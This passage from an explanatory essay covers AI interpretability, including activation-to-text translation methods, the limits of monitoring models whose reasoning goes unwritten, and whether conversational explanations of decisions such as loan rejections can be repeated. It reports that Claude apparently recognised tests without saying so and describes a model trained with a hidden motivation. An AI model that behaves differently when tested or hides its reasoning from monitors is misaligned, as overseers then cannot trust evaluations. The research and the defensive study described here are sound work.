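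Testing is also less useful if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers then need evidence that doesn't depend on what the system says or does.

### Checking the explanation against internal activity

Inside a language model, text becomes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating these into words. The researchers train two copies of the model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Both score higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

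Anthropic used these translations to look for things Claude hadn't put into words. One test checked whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the translations showed signs that Claude had recognised it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% for problems from a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations with users. If the translations are right, Claude registers some things it doesn't report, and even a long conversation might not uncover them.

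In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to have a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated investigators identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had access to the translations, and in less than 3% when they did not.

The translations are also text from a language model, so they can be fluent and false. Anthropic found that they sometimes quote phrases that don't appear in the original conversation. These errors are easy to catch by checking the conversation, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training rewards good reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. Anthropic's researchers look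 for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

By December 2026, Anthropic used tools that translate activations into text in some of the monitors for its deployed models, but according to Lindsey, the tools weren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A bank could use such a translation as a reason to investigate an explanation further, but not as proof that the explanation was true or false.

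Lindsey also explains why the need for such tools is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who rely on what a model writes may therefore see less of what it does. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Technical primer* (2026), warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers don't yet understand well.

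Kim and colleagues expected inspective methods to provide the completeness that conversation lacks, but this now looks some way off. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models fully to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. For now, checking a model's account against its internal activity means comparing one incomplete source with another. This can still expose a false explanation, as it did with Claude's maths problem, but only for people who have access to the model's internals. The loan applicant doesn't have that access, and neither does a bank that uses its model through another company's website.

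### Records and repeatability

Everyone sees the same heatmap or list of scores, so people can share it, criticise it and try to agree on what it means. One objection to agentic interpretability, which relies on conversation, is that it produces no such shared record. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a summary at the end, like meeting notes, which the user can check and help improve.

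This deals with part of the objection. A summary can record what the model told the applicant, and a colleague can check it against the transcript. But if the model gave her a false reason, an accurate summary will repeat it. The summary would be more useful if it stated each reason in a testable form, such as "With 24 months of credit and everything else unchanged, the application would have succeeded." An auditor could then run that application through the model several times.

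Two applicants with identical finances may also ask different questions and get different reasons for the same decision. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object that the resulting interpretation depends on the course of the conversation. This makes it hard to repeat a result, compare two methods fairly or work out what caused an effect. They also point out that models can make things up, particularly when asked about their own limitations.

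Kim and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They describe the user as "entangled" in the method because her replies help produce the explanation. Researchers can reduce the randomness in a model's output, but a slightly different question may still lead to a very different answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that even identical inputs can produce different decisions and explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users during development, which is cheap and easier to repeat.

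Zhu and colleagues' criticism matters most when researchers treat a single conversation as a measurement of the model. It matters less when they study whether such conversations help people, because everyone can talk freely and then take the same test. Zhang and colleagues did this with their image classifiers and found a clear benefit from conversation, even though people asked many different questions. But an average benefit isn't enough for an applicant who contests a rejection, because she needs the reason for her own case. If the model gives a different reason each time she asks, a court will want to know which of them, if any, led to the decision.
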